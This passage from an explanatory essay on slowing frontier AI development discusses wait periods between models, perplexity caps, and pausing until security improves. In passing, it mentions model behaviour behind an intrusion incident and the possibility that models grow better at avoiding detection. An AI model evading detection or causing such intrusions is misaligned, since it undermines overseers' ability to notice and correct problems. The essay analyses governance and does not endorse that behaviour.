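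Amodei also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. The length of the wait matters a lot if progress is accelerating. Suppose each doubling of research speed in Christiano's earlier example (12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on) requires one new model.

| Wait after each new model | Time for ten doublings |
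|---|---|
| None | 2.0 years |
| 14 days | 2.4 years |
| 60 days | 3.6 years |
| 90 days | 4.5 years |

The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited. A fixed wait would still be useful because it slows the fastest stages most. But fourteen days would give people little time to investigate a problem like Anthropic's, which took about six weeks to explain correctly.

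OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to agree on a series of limits to AI ability, and to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers being better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice between ten equally likely next words.

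Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that companies could easily game the measure and that it misses much of what makes a model capable. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at a task without making it better at predicting text. This is a serious flaw because such training contributed to the behaviour behind the Hugging Face intrusion. Still, two rivals were publicly discussing how to limit their own models less than five months after the summer's incidents.

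### Pausing now or later

Companies could also stop before the next warning. Christiano told Patel that they should pause work on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, China could steal the technology during an intelligence explosion, and a company that saw its models going wrong might no longer be able to slow down.

Suppose a company is six months ahead of its closest rival and wants to spend that lead on safety. If its secrets are secure, it can pause for six months and end up level with the rival. If the rival steals everything on the first day, the companies are already level, and each month the company pauses puts it a month behind. The slowdown would then protect people only if the rival slowed down too. A pause now would let the company improve its security while the systems that could be stolen are less dangerous.

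Christiano also doubts that companies' risk assessment and governance are good enough to notice when things start to go wrong. The Hugging Face case supports him, because OpenAI took about eight weeks to recognise what its staff had first seen in May. If AI progressed ten times as fast, the same delay would cover about a year and a half of progress at today's pace.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants companies to slow down but calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, that its benefits are too great to give up, and that people can build it safely. Agreement would also be difficult. In June, Anthropic had floated a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, but the Council on Foreign Relations points out that several well-funded companies in several countries would have to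 take part.

Another worry about pausing early is that people don't yet understand what is at stake. Most voters know AI as a useful product, and might resent a pause if they couldn't see its benefits. Politicians could then end it too soon and find it harder to call for another. There would be clearer evidence for a later pause, and safety researchers could spend the time studying AI more like the dangerous kind. But the clearest evidence might arrive after theft or competition had made a pause impossible.

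This worry applies much more to a worldwide halt than to Christiano's proposal, since companies can improve their security without first persuading the public. His pause also has a stated purpose and a condition for ending it. Its main weakness is that the condition might take years to meet. Anthropic describes protection against the best-equipped attackers as a "moonshot" that may need unconventional methods. If other companies kept working during those years, a company that paused could lose its lead anyway.

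Some critics doubt that the companies want to slow down. After Anthropic's June proposal, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. The six-week delay is some evidence against that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with parts of Amodei's plan for legislation but considers the safety standard that Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate". He thinks a company that races to set an example also encourages others to race.

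### What would settle the disagreement

Optimists and pessimists can both find support in the events of 2026. Their views predict different things about the next few years.

| Question | Evidence that warnings help | Evidence that they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Do warnings occur in time? | Developers catch problems while they are minor, and later searches find little that they missed | Victims or later searches keep revealing serious incidents |
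| Do people understand them? | The time from first sign to correct explanation falls from months to days | Companies keep blaming technical faults and then revising their account |
| Do developers change course? | Companies stay paused until they meet conditions they published beforehand, even if rivals gain | Companies restart on schedule regardless, or weaken their commitments as they approach them |

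A fall in reported incidents would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that AI had become safer, that companies were looking less carefully, or that models had become better at avoiding detection. Regular searches by outsiders with full access to the records would help distinguish between these explanations.

An early test will come in January, when Anthropic decides whether its security and alignment have improved enough to start the delayed training. Extending the delay would be costly, so it would be fairly convincing evidence that the company acts on warnings. If training starts on time, outsiders will need to know what standard Anthropic had set and whether the company met it.
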